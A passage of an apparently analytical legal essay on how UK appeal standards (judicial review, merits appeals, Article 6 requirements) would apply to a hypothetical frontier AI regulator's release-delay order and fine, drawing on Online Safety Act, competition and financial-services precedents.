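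In a review, the judge asks whether the regulator was entitled to make the order. If the order has to come from a judge instead, the judge must decide whether to make it, which gives the company more chance to dispute the facts. Even then, the judge may rely heavily on the regulator's technical evidence.

In the invented example, if the regulator needed advance approval, it would have to present its cyber test results to a court before the 12-week delay could begin. The developer would lose no revenue until a judge agreed, but it could release the model, perhaps irretrievably, while the judge was considering the evidence. Parliament could address this by letting the court make a short interim order on weaker proof, much as section 147 does for a likely breach.

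Advance court approval suits a withdrawal order better than a delay order, because a regulator acting against a service already on sale will often have time to go to court. SCL's summary of the select committee's proposal does not mention court approval for either order.

### The Wikimedia case

The Wikimedia Foundation, the US charity that hosts Wikipedia, and an anonymous volunteer editor brought the first challenge under the Act. In *Wikimedia Foundation v Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025), Mr Justice Johnson dismissed it but left open several ways for them to return to court.

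They challenged regulation 3, in which the Secretary of State defined Category 1. A service qualifies if it has more than 34 million monthly UK users and a content recommender system, meaning algorithms that affect how users come across one another's posts. A service with more than 7 million monthly UK users also qualifies if it has a recommender system and lets users forward or share posts. Ofcom had recommended these criteria after research into what makes content spread easily, quickly and widely.

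Wikipedia has about 26 million UK users a month, and most of them read only the articles they look for. Some of its tools might still fall within the definition, such as the New Pages Feed, which uses algorithms to sort new articles for volunteer moderators to check. The foundation said that Category 1 duties would be unworkable for an encyclopaedia whose articles combine the edits of many anonymous people. Wikipedia might have to cut its UK audience by about three quarters to avoid those duties.

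The claimants had four grounds:

- The Secretary of State had not considered, as the Act required, how user numbers and a service's features affect the spread of content.
- The decision was irrational, because its reasoning was flawed and the criteria were too broad.
- Regulation 3 breached the Convention rights to privacy, freedom of expression and freedom of association.
- It was discriminatory or irrational to treat a charity like a profit-making social media company.

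The judge allowed the first two grounds to proceed but rejected them. He said the Act required the Secretary of State to consider the effect of features in general, not every way each service might use them. Officials had warned ministers that Wikipedia might be an "outlier". They had looked at ways to exclude it but advised against them because a narrower definition could create loopholes and Ofcom had no more detailed evidence to offer.

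On irrationality, the judge accepted that the criteria might catch services with no real risk of viral content. But a policymaker may choose a broad rule knowing that it will catch some harmless cases, and nobody had produced a better worked-out alternative. He agreed with the claimants that courts can review decisions on technical subjects, but the technical subject, Ofcom's research and Parliament's approval of the regulation all made him more cautious. Ofcom, the officials and two Secretaries of State would all have had to miss any basic flaw in the logic.

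The judge refused permission on the human rights grounds because only a victim of a breach can sue under the Human Rights Act, and he would not treat the claimants as victims of a rule that might not apply to them. The Wikimedia Foundation had told Ofcom that Wikipedia was outside Category 1, but in court it argued only that Wikipedia was likely to be inside. Neither side asked the judge to settle the question.

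Johnson stressed that his ruling did not give Ofcom and ministers a "green light" to impede Wikipedia's operations significantly, and that they would have to justify any such interference as proportionate. He said the foundation could seek judicial review if Ofcom wrongly put Wikipedia in Category 1, though section 167 gives a provider an appeal on the same principles. If the categorisation was right but the duties would stop Wikipedia operating, the Secretary of State might have to consider changing the regulation or granting an exemption, and a court could review any failure to act.

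None of that proved necessary, because Ofcom confirmed in July 2026 that Wikipedia does not currently qualify for Category 1, although it is on a watch list (Mondaq, *Challenging Ofcom Under The Online Safety Act*, 2026). Mondaq treats the case as a sign that an early challenge can be useful even if it fails. That may be right, but the foundation had also made its arguments directly to Ofcom, and they might have succeeded without the lawsuit.

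### Appeals before the Upper Tribunal

Ofcom published its register of categorised services in July 2026. By September, Meta had served notice of an appeal over the categorisation of Instagram and WhatsApp, according to Eastern Eye's *Why is Meta fighting Ofcom on multiple fronts*. Roblox and Quora were also challenging their categorisation. Meta told Biometric Update that it objects to Ofcom's interpretation of the Act, not the Act itself (*Meta appeals Ofcom’s categorization of Instagram, WhatsApp in effort to stall OSA*). Companies have a better chance when they dispute Ofcom's interpretation of the law than when they dispute its judgement.

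As of 10 November 2026, there was no reported Upper Tribunal ruling on any of these appeals, and no reported appeal against a fine. Ofcom had imposed about £7 million in fines by October, but most of it was still unpaid. A company with no assets in the UK may find it easier to ignore a fine than to appeal. Nobody yet knows how closely the Upper Tribunal will examine the evidence behind a large fine, or what directions it will give when it sends a decision back.

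### What would carry over to frontier AI

Sections 167 and 168 apply only to the Ofcom decisions they list, so Parliament would have to create new appeal rights for a frontier AI regulator. Some AI companies may come under Ofcom's regime anyway, because the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets the government extend the Online Safety Act to more AI chatbots, according to Linklaters. A company running one of those chatbots could presumably appeal an Ofcom fine under section 168. However, the Online Safety Act's appeal sections don't cover anything like an order to delay a release.

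The ruling on information notices would be the most useful precedent. Suppose the AI regulator demanded three weeks of access to an unreleased model, under a statute that required its demands to be proportionate. A developer that objected would need to show how much work the access caused beyond its own safety testing, and a general complaint that its engineers were busy would probably fail. The judges left open a question about repeated requests, which could matter a great deal to developers that release a new version every few months.

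The Wikimedia judgment would help the government defend a general rule. Ministers might, for example, let the regulator delay any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. A developer could complain that the rule caught a harmless model, but the court would probably ask whether the developer could suggest a more accurate rule that was also workable. A developer that sued before the regulator had ruled on its model should also avoid the foundation's mistake by asking the court to decide whether the rule applied to it.

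The case would be less help to a regulator defending a delay order made against a single developer. The judge was cautious partly because regulation 3 had no immediate effect on any service and ministers could amend it once its effects were clearer. A delay order would hurt the developer from the first day, and Parliament would not have voted on it. The developer could also easily show that it was directly affected. The court would still respect the regulator's technical expertise, so the developer's advantage might be modest.

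The rules for third parties would need more thought. A hospital that had built a product on the delayed model might have a sufficient interest to appeal, but a three-month limit is slightly longer than the 12-week order in the example, so the hospital could apply in time and still find that the order had expired. If a safety group appealed because it thought 12 weeks too short and won, the tribunal could only quash the order, which might leave no delay at all until the regulator made a new one. If the regulator had refused to delay the model, a provision modelled on section 168 would give the group nothing to appeal against.

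The costs rule depends on how the regulator is funded. Ofcom regulates more than 100,000 companies and can spread its legal costs across those that pay fees. A frontier AI regulator might have only a few developers to charge, so a developer that appealed would pay a noticeable share of the regulator's legal costs as well as its own. If the Treasury funded the regulator instead, the Tribunal Procedure Committee's reason for keeping the usual rule would no longer apply.

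## What a merits appeal to the Competition Appeal Tribunal decides

Ofcom enforces both the Online Safety Act and, in telecoms, competition law. When a company appeals an Ofcom fine under the Competition Act 1998, the CAT can examine the facts again, set a different fine or take a new decision in Ofcom's place. The Upper Tribunal cannot change the amount of an Ofcom fine under the Online Safety Act.

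The Competition Act forbids abuse of a dominant market position and agreements that restrict competition. The CMA enforces it across the economy, while Ofcom and other regulators have similar powers in their own sectors. They can order a company to end a breach and fine it up to 10% of its turnover.

### From notice of appeal to judgment

The company files a notice of appeal explaining where the regulator went wrong on the facts or the law. The Competition Appeal Tribunal (CAT) then decides the case "on the merits by reference to the grounds of appeal". So if a company disputes only the size of its fine, the finding of a breach stands. Anyone else with a sufficient interest can also appeal, according to the CAT's *Proceedings under the Competition Act 1998*. A competitor might appeal if the regulator found no breach.

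The CAT can hear new evidence, and witnesses sometimes decide the outcome. *What's the Appeal?* (Gilbert, 2018) gives the example of a 2011 case against Imperial Tobacco. The Office of Fair Trading (OFT), a predecessor of the CMA, had decided that Imperial's agreements with shops made its cigarette prices move in step with those of a rival, Gallaher. According to the Court of Appeal in *Pfizer Incorporated & Anor v The Competition and Markets Authority* (Green, Snowden and Zacaroli, 2026), witnesses who were parties to the agreements denied at the hearing that the agreements worked that way. The OFT admitted that it had described the agreements too narrowly and asked the CAT to uphold the decision on a broader version of its case. The CAT refused and set the decision aside.

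The regulator has to prove the breach, and the company is presumed innocent, because the law treats these fines as close to criminal penalties. For the same reason, the Court of Appeal has held that the company must be able to go to a tribunal with full jurisdiction, meaning the power to examine every question of fact and law that matters to the dispute. *Beyond ECN+ Directive* (Rodger and Brook) lists the court's conditions, which include the power to replace the regulator's assessment with the tribunal's own. A release-delay order involves no alleged breach, so Parliament would have to decide whether the regulator must prove that a model is dangerous or the developer must prove that it is safe.

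The CAT can confirm the decision, set aside all or part of it, or send it back to the regulator. It can also change a fine or make any decision that the regulator could have made. It can confirm a decision while rejecting one of the findings of fact behind it.

With fines, the CAT asks whether the overall figure was appropriate and then checks its answer against the CMA's published guidance. In a 2005 case about replica football kit, it cut the fine on JJB Sports from about £8.4 million to £6.7 million and the fine on Umbro from about £6.6 million to £5.3 million. It also raised the fine on Allsports from £1.35 million to £1.42 million, the first time it had increased a fine. A developer that appealed against its fine under this system would therefore run a small risk of having it increased.

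### Why the tribunal does not start again

A merits appeal is still an appeal against a particular decision. In 2020 the Court of Appeal described the regulator's decision as the "starting, middle and end point" of the case. The CAT has to read the decision fairly, identify any error in it, and decide whether the error was material to the regulator's conclusion. For example, a wrong figure in a table would not overturn a decision that was plainly right despite the mistake.

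The rule also restricts regulators. In the tobacco case, the OFT could not abandon the theory in its decision and defend the result with a different theory.

It is less clear what the CAT should do when the regulator has taken one of several reasonable views. Some lawyers have argued that the tribunal should leave a reasonable view alone if the regulator had a sound factual basis for it. They rely on two CAT rulings from 2008, one on telecoms (T-Mobile v Ofcom) and one on water. Gilbert doubts that the CAT shows this restraint and thinks it gives little weight to regulators' expertise. The water case partly supports him. Ofwat, the water regulator, had found no breach by Welsh Water, but the CAT substituted its own finding that the company had abused its dominance.

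Regulators have some freedom in how they investigate. In excessive pricing cases, the CMA can choose how to assess whether a price is unfair. It must fairly evaluate any other method or evidence the company puts forward, but if the company puts forward nothing, the CMA can rely on its own method alone. A frontier AI regulator might have similar freedom to choose its tests, in which case a developer would be wise to submit its own results before the regulator decides.

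Either side can take the case to the Court of Appeal, but only on a point of law. Its judges are reluctant to overturn the CAT's view of the evidence, because CAT panels combine legal, financial, business and economic experience that an ordinary appeal court may lack.

### Ten years of the phenytoin case

Phenytoin is an old epilepsy drug that doctors now rarely prescribe. Pfizer sold it under the brand name Epanutin, so it was subject to price controls for branded medicines. In September 2012 Pfizer sold the UK marketing rights to Flynn Pharma for £1 but kept making the capsules. Flynn dropped the brand name, so the price controls no longer applied.

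The price of the most widely sold pack rose from £2.21 to £59.53. NHS spending on the capsules rose from £2.3 million in 2012 to £50 million in 2013. The NHS could not easily buy from anyone else, because clinical guidance advised keeping stable patients on the same manufacturer's capsules.

In December 2016 the CMA decided that Pfizer and Flynn had abused dominant positions by charging unfair prices. It fined Pfizer £84 million and Flynn £5.2 million, and both companies appealed.

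In 2018 the CAT agreed that the companies were dominant, but found that the CMA had not looked closely enough at their comparison with the price of phenytoin tablets or their argument about the drug's value to patients, which the CMA had put at nil. The CAT did not find that the prices were fair. It could in principle have settled that question itself, but it said it would need more information, particularly about the tablet market, and was in no position to obtain and test it, so it sent the case back to the CMA.

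A successful judicial review would have had the same outcome, but the companies might well have lost a judicial review. The CAT accepted that the CMA had given "some consideration" to tablets but objected to its lack of depth, which might not have met the stricter *BAA* test for inadequate enquiry.

The CMA appealed and partly succeeded in 2020. According to the CMA, the Court of Appeal held that the CAT had been wrong to require more than a "cost plus" calculation (the cost of making the drug plus a reasonable return) to show that the prices were excessive. But the court upheld the CAT's findings on tablets and patient benefit, because these were factual findings the CAT was entitled to make.

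The CMA investigated again and reached the same conclusion in July 2022. This time it fined Pfizer about £63 million and Flynn £6.7 million. The companies appealed again.

In November 2024 the CAT set aside the second decision as well, and its criticisms were much harsher. It said the CMA had made up its mind in advance, ignored evidence that helped the companies and reversed the burden of proof. It also thought the CMA had treated any price above cost plus as automatically illegal.

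The CAT then took the decision itself, which A&O Shearman's *UK Competition Appeal Tribunal fines Pfizer and Flynn Pharma* notes was unusual because the CAT normally sends such cases back. The companies had won their appeals but gained almost nothing. The CAT found all four alleged breaches proved against Flynn and three of the four against Pfizer, whose fine fell by 1%, to £62.37 million. The Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Reasoned Order (Costs)* (2025) left each side to pay its own costs.

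In June 2026 Green and colleagues set aside the CAT's entire judgment. They held that the CMA had not made the errors the CAT attributed to it, including being biased and treating every price above cost plus as illegal. They also found the CAT inconsistent because it had called the CMA irrational for disregarding the prices of other epilepsy drugs, but then gave those prices no role in its own decision.

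The judges said they would have been reluctant to interfere if the CAT had understood the CMA's decision and disagreed with it, but misreading the decision was an error of law. A merits tribunal therefore has wide freedom to reject a regulator's reasoning, as long as it first describes that reasoning accurately.

The judges left open whether to restore the CMA's 2022 decision and its fines. On 23 November 2026 Pfizer and Flynn asked them to send the case back to the CAT instead (Barnard, 2026, *Pfizer, Flynn Seek To Send £70M Drug Fine Row Back To CAT*).

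The CMA concluded twice, and the CAT once, that the companies had broken the law. Merits review mostly changed the reasoning and the depth of the evidence. It had less direct effect on the fines, since Pfizer's fell by about £21 million between the CMA's two decisions and by only £630,000 when the CAT remade the second.

### Rescuing a flawed decision

Egerton-Doyle (2023) argues in *Appeals of Digital Markets Unit decisions* that merits appeals can help regulators and the public, although people often assume that they favour the companies that regulators act against. Egerton-Doyle, a competition lawyer at Linklaters, was writing while Parliament debated how large technology companies should be able to challenge the CMA's new powers over digital markets.

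Egerton-Doyle argues that when a regulator's mistake would force a judicial review court to quash a decision, a merits tribunal can correct the decision immediately if it has the evidence to do so. She says that when a court sends a decision back, the regulator has usually taken longer to retake it than the court case lasted, and that no order binds the company in the meantime.

In her example, the CMA found in 2021 that Auden Mckenzie and Actavis UK had charged unfair prices for hydrocortisone tablets. In 2023 the CAT found a mistake in the CMA's decision and said that, in a judicial review, the mistake "would almost certainly be the end" of the decision. The CAT itself dealt with the question, to avoid the cost and delay of sending the case back.

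According to the CMA, the Court of Appeal upheld the CMA's findings on unfair pricing in July 2026. The court sent the companies' appeals against their fines back to the CAT because the CAT had not properly addressed their arguments.

The CAT's attempt to rescue the phenytoin case failed because it used an unfair procedure. Green and colleagues accepted that the CAT had the power to take a new decision, but said that how it should proceed depends on the size of the error. The CAT can probably correct a regulator's arithmetic straight away from the arguments it has already heard, but if the whole investigation was biased, as the CAT believed, correcting it amounts to starting a new case.

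The CAT should therefore have issued its ruling against the CMA first and asked the parties what should happen next. Pfizer and Flynn could have argued that the case should end there. The CMA could have asked the CAT to send the case back to it, or offered a revised case. If the CAT was inclined to find against the companies, it should have warned them first, as the CMA must before it finds a breach.

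The CAT had instead invented a new test, based on what an imaginary patient with a GP's medical knowledge and a well above average income would pay for the drug. Neither the companies nor the CMA had had a chance to comment on this patient. The CAT also lacked evidence on some points and tried to compensate by making assumptions in the companies' favour, though the companies disputed that the assumptions favoured them.

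The rescue argument is convincing for narrow mistakes but much weaker for large ones. When the tribunal has to rebuild a decision, it must hear the parties again and perhaps gather more evidence, which takes up much of the time it hoped to save.

### How telecoms appeals moved off the merits

The CAT used to decide appeals against Ofcom's telecoms decisions on the merits, but the Digital Economy Act 2017 now requires it to apply judicial review principles.

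Egerton-Doyle cites an official impact assessment, which found that some appeals that had succeeded on the merits would probably have failed under the new standard. She says most of these came from challengers to the established companies or from other third parties. Third parties rarely see how the regulator reached its decision, so they have trouble finding a procedural fault, though they may still be able to show that the decision was wrong.

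Her objection to the change is serious, but the impact assessment can support either side. If Ofcom was wrong in those cases, similar mistakes would now survive an appeal. But the CAT may have merely preferred its own view to a reasonable one of Ofcom's, which the new standard would prevent. Finding out which happened more often would require examining the individual cases.

Parliament kept some merits appeals in the telecoms legislation. The Competition Appeal Tribunal says it still hears merits appeals against certain decisions by the Secretary of State. These include decisions to suspend or restrict a communications provider's right to operate. Such decisions resemble an order to withdraw an AI model more closely than most of Ofcom's decisions do, which would help a developer argue that such a drastic order should be open to a merits appeal.

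In July 2026, the government proposed a compromise under which the CAT would take over the appeals about water, energy, telecoms, aviation and post that the CMA now hears. Mayer Brown's *Swifter And Simpler* (2026) explains that the CAT would apply judicial review principles while taking "due account of the merits". It would ask whether the regulator's decision was materially wrong, without rehearing the whole case, and would have controlled powers to admit new evidence and allow cross-examination.

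It is uncertain whether this will become law. The consultation closed in September. According to Travers Smith's *UK Competition Reform Not A Priority For Burnham* (2026), the new Prime Minister appears to have shelved a related bill on mergers and market investigations. If the proposal goes ahead, ministers designing a frontier AI regulator could adopt its standard, which falls between the two existing ones. The courts would still have to decide how much account of the merits is "due".

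### A merits appeal against the release-delay order

Suppose Parliament gave the invented developer a merits appeal to the CAT, modelled on the Competition Act. With the safeguards off, the model had completed nine of the 30 simulated attacks unaided and another 12 with hints.

The developer could dispute what these figures meant as well as whether the regulator had reported them correctly. It might argue that an attack completed with an expert's hints is weak evidence of what an ordinary criminal could do. The people who designed and ran the tests, probably from the regulator or AISI, would have to defend the scoring under cross-examination, and the developer's engineers would face questions about the model.

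The developer could also rerun the tests with the safeguards on and submit the results. If the model then completed only one attack, the CAT could decide that the delay was wrong, even if the regulator had acted reasonably on the evidence it had. Unless the CAT found this, the regulator would still have a case, because criminals might find ways around the safeguards. Security specialists would probably disagree about how easily criminals could do so.

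Comparisons with other models would matter too, much as the comparison with tablets did in the phenytoin case. If a rival model already on sale could complete the same nine attacks, the developer would argue that the delay protected nobody. The regulator would need a detailed answer, such as evidence that the rival's service detects misuse sooner or that the rival model is much slower and more expensive to run.

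The developer could also challenge the forecast of harm. The CAT could question the regulator's five specialists and the developer's own expert, and prefer the minority who expected no increase in attacks. It is hard to say whether it would. On the restrained view of its role, the CAT should accept the regulator's forecast because it was tenable, but Gilbert's account of how the CAT behaves suggests the developer would have a real chance. Even if the CAT accepted the forecast, it could still shorten the delay.

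The tobacco case suggests that the regulator could not defend its order on appeal by raising a different risk for the first time. If the order was about cyber attacks, for example, the regulator could not argue that the model might help someone make a biological weapon. It would need to make a new order and give the developer a chance to respond.

The CAT would have more trouble with missing tests, because it cannot carry out its own investigation. If nobody had tested an important part of the model, it might have to send the case back, as it did in the phenytoin case in 2018.

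A merits appeal could sometimes help the regulator. Suppose it had misread the results as showing 21 unaided attacks instead of nine. If a court quashed the order in a judicial review, the developer could release the model before the regulator made another order. In a merits appeal, the CAT could correct the figure, hear both sides on whether nine attacks justified the delay, and uphold the order if it decided they did. Avoiding a gap between orders could matter more than anything else in the case if the developer planned to publish the model for anyone to download.

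It is doubtful whether the CAT currently has the right expertise. A panel consists of a chairman and two other members, and Rodger and Brook give economics, business and accountancy as examples of members' non-legal backgrounds. Clifford Chance considers the CAT better suited than the CMA to hear appeals from sector regulators (*The UK government's proposed competition law reforms*, 2026), but its example is price controls, an economic question. A panel of economists could follow the statistics in a cyber test and would be used to forecasts based on incomplete data, but it would be less able to tell whether a simulated attack resembled a real one.

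The government could appoint computer scientists to the CAT, and would probably have to if it wanted the Court of Appeal to trust the tribunal's view of the technical evidence. But if only one member of a panel of three understood the tests, the other two might rely heavily on that member's opinion, and neither the developer nor the regulator could cross-examine that member.

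## Why fines and orders can have different appeal standards

Parliament could let the hypothetical developer appeal its £20 million fine on the merits, but allow it to challenge the 12-week delay only on judicial review principles. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which lets the CMA set rules for the most powerful technology companies, divides appeals in this way. The main legal reason is the right to a fair hearing under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

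### From a fair hearing to full jurisdiction

Article 6 gives everyone, including companies, the right to a fair hearing by an independent and impartial tribunal when a public body decides their civil rights or a criminal charge against them. A regulator that investigates a company and then rules on the case is not an independent tribunal. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the Department for Business and Trade accepted that this applies to the CMA in their *European Convention on Human Rights Memorandum* (2023) on the digital markets Bill. The regulator may still decide the case if the company can then go to a court that makes up for the regulator's lack of independence.

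The powers needed by the court reviewing a decision depend largely on whether the decision counts as a criminal charge under the European Convention on Human Rights, which has its own test for this. Courts look at how national law classifies the measure, what kind of offence it is, and how severe the penalty could be. Either of the last two can be enough, so a fine may count as criminal even if Parliament calls it civil and nobody can go to prison.

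The European Court of Human Rights applied this test to a competition fine in *Affaire A. Menarini Diagnostics S.R.L. c. Italie* (2011). Italy's competition authority had fined Menarini €6 million for price fixing and market sharing. The court found that the fine was criminal in nature because it was large and was meant to punish the company and deter it from doing the same again. It rejected the Italian government's argument that the law protected competition and had nothing to do with crime.

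The invented developer's fine is more than three times as large and punishes it for withholding access, so it would very probably count as criminal too. The developer would then need a right to challenge the fine in a court with full jurisdiction. According to the Menarini judgment, such a court can change the decision in every respect, on both facts and law.

This does not necessarily require a merits appeal. Menarini lost by six votes to one, even though the Italian courts had described their own review as "weak".

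### Whether judicial review is enough for a fine

The Italian courts had said that they could not replace the competition authority's technical judgement with their own, and one of them admitted that this made the company's defence less effective. The judges in Strasbourg gave more weight to what the Italian courts had done in practice. Those courts had examined the evidence, and they had the power to check the authority's technical assessments and replace the fine.

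A UK court could do much of this in a judicial review. In Cérélia, the Court of Appeal read all the disputed evidence for itself. The Human Rights Act also requires courts and tribunals to respect Article 6, so they could examine a fine more closely than other decisions. The departments expected the CAT to hear evidence and disagree with the CMA's findings of fact if Article 6 required it.

This side's best precedent is a ruling on Cyprus from the same year. The Cypriot broadcasting regulator had fined Sigma Radio Television for a series of programmes and kept the money for its own budget. Cyprus's Supreme Court could confirm or annul the fines but could not substitute its own decision. The European Court of Human Rights held that this was enough. The Supreme Court had answered the company's arguments point by point and could have annulled the fines if the regulator had misunderstood the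 facts or made inadequate enquiries.

However, the Sigma ruling is weak support for reviewing a £20 million fine in the same way. The court dealt with the case as one about civil rights and did not decide whether the fines were criminal. The regulator could fine a national television station at most 5,000 Cypriot pounds for each day of a breach. Sigma also had not argued in the Cypriot courts that the fines were disproportionate.

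The Menarini ruling causes difficulty for some UK statutes as well, because the judges gave weight to the Italian courts' power to replace the fine. The Upper Tribunal has no such power over Ofcom's fines under the Online Safety Act.

Two of the seven judges in Menarini wanted a stricter rule. Judge Pinto de Albuquerque, who dissented, said a court with full jurisdiction must be able to correct a regulator's errors of assessment even when they are not obvious. He counted more than 60 references to the authority's decision in the first Italian court's judgment and more than 40 in the second's, and thought the judges had merely repeated the authority's reasoning. Judge Sajó agreed with this principle but voted with the majority because he believed the second court had examined the substance of the case despite saying it could not.

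The EU's Court of Justice later followed Menarini in a case about the lift manufacturer Schindler. As Competition Policy International explains, the Court held that EU courts can change a competition fine and cannot rely on the European Commission's discretion when they review one.

A UK tribunal would probably satisfy Article 6 if it decided the disputed facts for itself and could change the fine, whatever the statute called the standard of review. It would be much less likely to do so if it only asked whether the regulator's findings were rational and could only send the fine back to the regulator.

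Even if a developer won this argument, the fine might stand. UK courts must interpret legislation compatibly with the Convention if they can, but they cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. If a section plainly ruled out full jurisdiction, a higher court could only declare it incompatible and leave Parliament to decide whether to change it.

### Why Article 6 asks less of an order

A release-delay order is meant to prevent harm, so it would not normally count as a criminal charge. The departments take the same view of the CMA's digital markets orders, even though a company that disobeys one can be fined. These orders affect a civil right, which the departments describe as the right to carry on a business without undue interference from the state.

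When only civil rights are at stake, the court hearing the challenge needs enough power to deal with the dispute, but it does not need the power to retake the decision. To judge whether that court has enough power, the European Court of Human Rights considers whether the subject needs specialist knowledge, how fair the regulator's own procedure was, and what the parties disagree about.

Two UK cases show how this works. In Bryan (1995), planners had ordered a man to demolish two buildings. The High Court could not reconsider the merits of the planning decision, but the European Court of Human Rights found its review sufficient because planning involves specialist judgement and an inspector had already held a fair inquiry. In Tsfayo (2006), a woman said she had good reason for claiming housing benefit late, and a board that included local councillors did not believe her. Their council would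 have had to pay part of the benefit. The dispute was about whether she was telling the truth, which needed no specialist knowledge to decide, and the High Court could not hear her evidence again. The European Court found a breach of Article 6.

Most disputes about a release-delay order would look more like Bryan, because forecasting how criminals would use a model requires expertise and the regulator would probably have consulted the developer first. But if the main dispute were over a simple past event, such as whether an engineer had switched off a filter, the developer could argue that its case was like Tsfayo.

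That comparison might fail. In Ali (2015), a homeless woman said she had never received an important letter from her council, but an official decided that she had. The county court could not decide for itself whether she had received it. The European Court of Human Rights still found no breach, partly because the official's decision was part of a wider welfare scheme with its own safeguards.

The regulator's own procedure matters too. In Wright (2009), the House of Lords considered a scheme that let ministers provisionally bar care workers from their jobs before hearing their side, and held that it breached Article 6. A frontier AI regulator that imposed a long delay without first hearing the developer would face a similar objection, even if it called the delay provisional. If it barred a developer for a year as punishment for lying to testers, the ban might count as a criminal charge under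 Article 6.

The distinction between fines and orders can seem odd to a company because it depends on whether a measure is a punishment, not on how much it costs. The delay costs the developer £48 million, but Article 6 gives the developer stronger protection against the £20 million fine. Article 6 only sets a minimum, so Parliament could also allow a merits appeal against the delay. The reasons for not doing so concern speed and trust in the regulator's expertise.

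### How the digital markets Bill came to treat fines differently

The government originally wanted judicial review principles to apply to all the main digital markets decisions, including fines. Microsoft asked for a merits standard in its evidence on the Bill. A September 2023 paper from the International Center for Law & Economics, a research group often sceptical of regulation, criticised the plan to let the CMA write rules, judge breaches of them and impose large fines without full merits review.

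That November, the government agreed to allow merits appeals against fines but kept the judicial review standard for other decisions. Clifford Chance (2023) described the government's amendments as a concession to people who wanted closer scrutiny of the CMA. In a speech published on the website Parallel Parliament, a Labour speaker welcomed keeping judicial review for regulatory decisions. The speaker accepted that speed mattered less for fines, but feared that merits appeals would let large companies reduce them significantly.

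Egerton-Doyle, who favours merits appeals more generally, called the change on fines sensible. She thought litigation about the Convention would otherwise have been "inevitable", according to Project DISCO, a technology industry blog. The blog says she was referring to the right to property, but the government's memorandum addresses the point under Article 6, which fits the case law better.

The compromise also included a duty on the CMA to act proportionately when it sets rules for a company. Peers were still arguing about this in May 2024, ten days before the Bill became law. Lord Pannick, a barrister, pressed the minister on why the test should apply even where the Convention does not require it (Parallel Parliament, *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill Debate*, 2024). The duty gives companies an extra argument in a judicial review. However, the CMA need only consider that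 a rule is proportionate, and Cérélia suggests this wording would leave it considerable discretion.

The Act also reduced scrutiny of one kind of order. Under the Competition Act, the CMA can issue an interim measures direction, which requires a company to stop doing something during an investigation. The CAT used to hear appeals against these directions on the merits. Since January 2025 it has had to apply judicial review principles, a change listed as clause 124 in UK Parliament's *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill*. These directions are temporary, urgent and preventive, so they are probably the closest thing in competition law to a release-delay order. Ministers who wanted judicial review for delay orders could cite this change as a recent precedent.

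### Five statutory models

Under section 103 of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act, the CAT reviews most digital markets decisions on judicial review principles. If it finds a fault, it can quash the decision and send it back to the CMA. For fines, section 89 instead applies the appeal rules in section 114 of the Enterprise Act 2002. Section 114 does not use the phrase "on the merits", but it lets the CAT quash the fine or replace it with whatever smaller amount it considers appropriate. A company that appeals therefore cannot end up with a larger fine, as Allsports did in the football kit case.

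It is less clear how the CAT should treat the finding that the company broke the rules. Section 103 excludes decisions about "the imposition of a penalty" but does not mention findings of breach. The CMA might therefore argue that the CAT must review the finding on judicial review principles, even when hearing a full appeal against the fine. Article 6 is a strong reason to reject that argument, because an appeal against a fine is of little use if the tribunal has to assume the company broke the rules.

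The Football Governance Act 2025 created a regulator for English men's professional football. Under section 85, the Competition Appeal Tribunal decides appeals against certain decisions, listed by Parliament, on the merits and the others on judicial review principles. The list lets Parliament choose the standard for each decision separately, so it could include a serious order even if Article 6 did not require a merits appeal.

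Operators of essential services, and digital services such as cloud providers, can appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, which hears a wide range of appeals against public bodies. Under regulation 19A of the *Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018*, the four grounds of appeal are a material error of fact, a breach of procedure that seriously harmed the company, an error of law, and irrationality, which includes a lack of proportionality.

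Regulation 19B requires the tribunal to apply judicial review principles to both enforcement notices and fines, even though these grounds look fairly generous. The tribunal can only confirm the decision, or quash it and send it back to the regulator. Regulation 19B also treats the regulator's new decision as final, so a company that still objected would probably have to ask the High Court for judicial review.

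The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would bring more companies under this system. In February 2026, Narayan told the committee examining the Bill that it would make only "consequential changes" to enforcement and appeals (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 22*, 2026). That doesn't suggest a move to merits appeals. The Bill's higher fines would strengthen a company's argument that Article 6 requires more than the current form of appeal.

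Data protection law gives companies broader rights of appeal. Under section 163 of the Data Protection Act 2018, the First-tier Tribunal can review any finding of fact behind a fine or an enforcement notice. It can also replace the decision if it thinks the regulator should have used its discretion differently. In 2021 it cut a fine on Doorstep Dispensaree, a London pharmacy that had left patients' records in a yard, from £275,000 to £92,000, partly because the regulator had greatly overestimated the number of documents.

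In financial services, a company that objects to a decision by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can refer it to the Upper Tribunal under section 133 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. The tribunal can consider any relevant evidence, including evidence that the FCA never saw. If the case is about a fine, the tribunal decides what the FCA should do. In most other cases, such as an order that restricts a firm's business, the tribunal can decide the disputed facts and law, but if it disagrees with the FCA, it sends the decision back and the FCA must reconsider it in line with the tribunal's findings.

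| Decision | Forum | Standard | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digital markets rules and orders | CAT | Judicial review principles | Quash and remit |
| Digital markets fines | CAT | CAT decides what is appropriate | Quash or reduce the fine |
| Football decisions on the statutory list | CAT | Merits | Confirm, set aside, remit, or make any decision open to the regulator |
| Other football decisions | CAT | Judicial review principles | Quash and remit |
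| Cyber security notices and fines | First-tier Tribunal | Judicial review principles | Confirm, or quash and remit |
| Data protection notices and fines | First-tier Tribunal | Merits | Cancel or replace |
| Financial services fines | Upper Tribunal | Merits | Decide the right action and direct the regulator to take it |
| Most other financial services decisions | Upper Tribunal | Tribunal decides facts and law, regulator keeps its discretion | Dismiss, or remit with binding findings |

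### The invented delay and fine under each model

Suppose the tribunal accepts that the developer withheld access but thinks £12 million would be the right fine. It also thinks a six-week delay would have been enough, though the regulator's choice of 12 weeks was rational and lawful.

Under the digital markets model, the tribunal would cut the fine to £12 million but leave the delay at 12 weeks. The developer would save £8 million. Shortening the delay to six weeks would have saved it another £24 million.

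The result under the football model would depend on which decisions Parliament listed. If it listed both, the tribunal could impose the smaller fine and the shorter delay. If it listed only the fine, the outcome would be the same as under the digital markets model.

Under the cyber model, the developer would probably lose both appeals, as it would under the Online Safety Act's rules. It could argue that a £20 million fine was disproportionate, or that Article 6 required the tribunal to look at the amount more closely. Even if the developer won, the regulator would decide the new amount.

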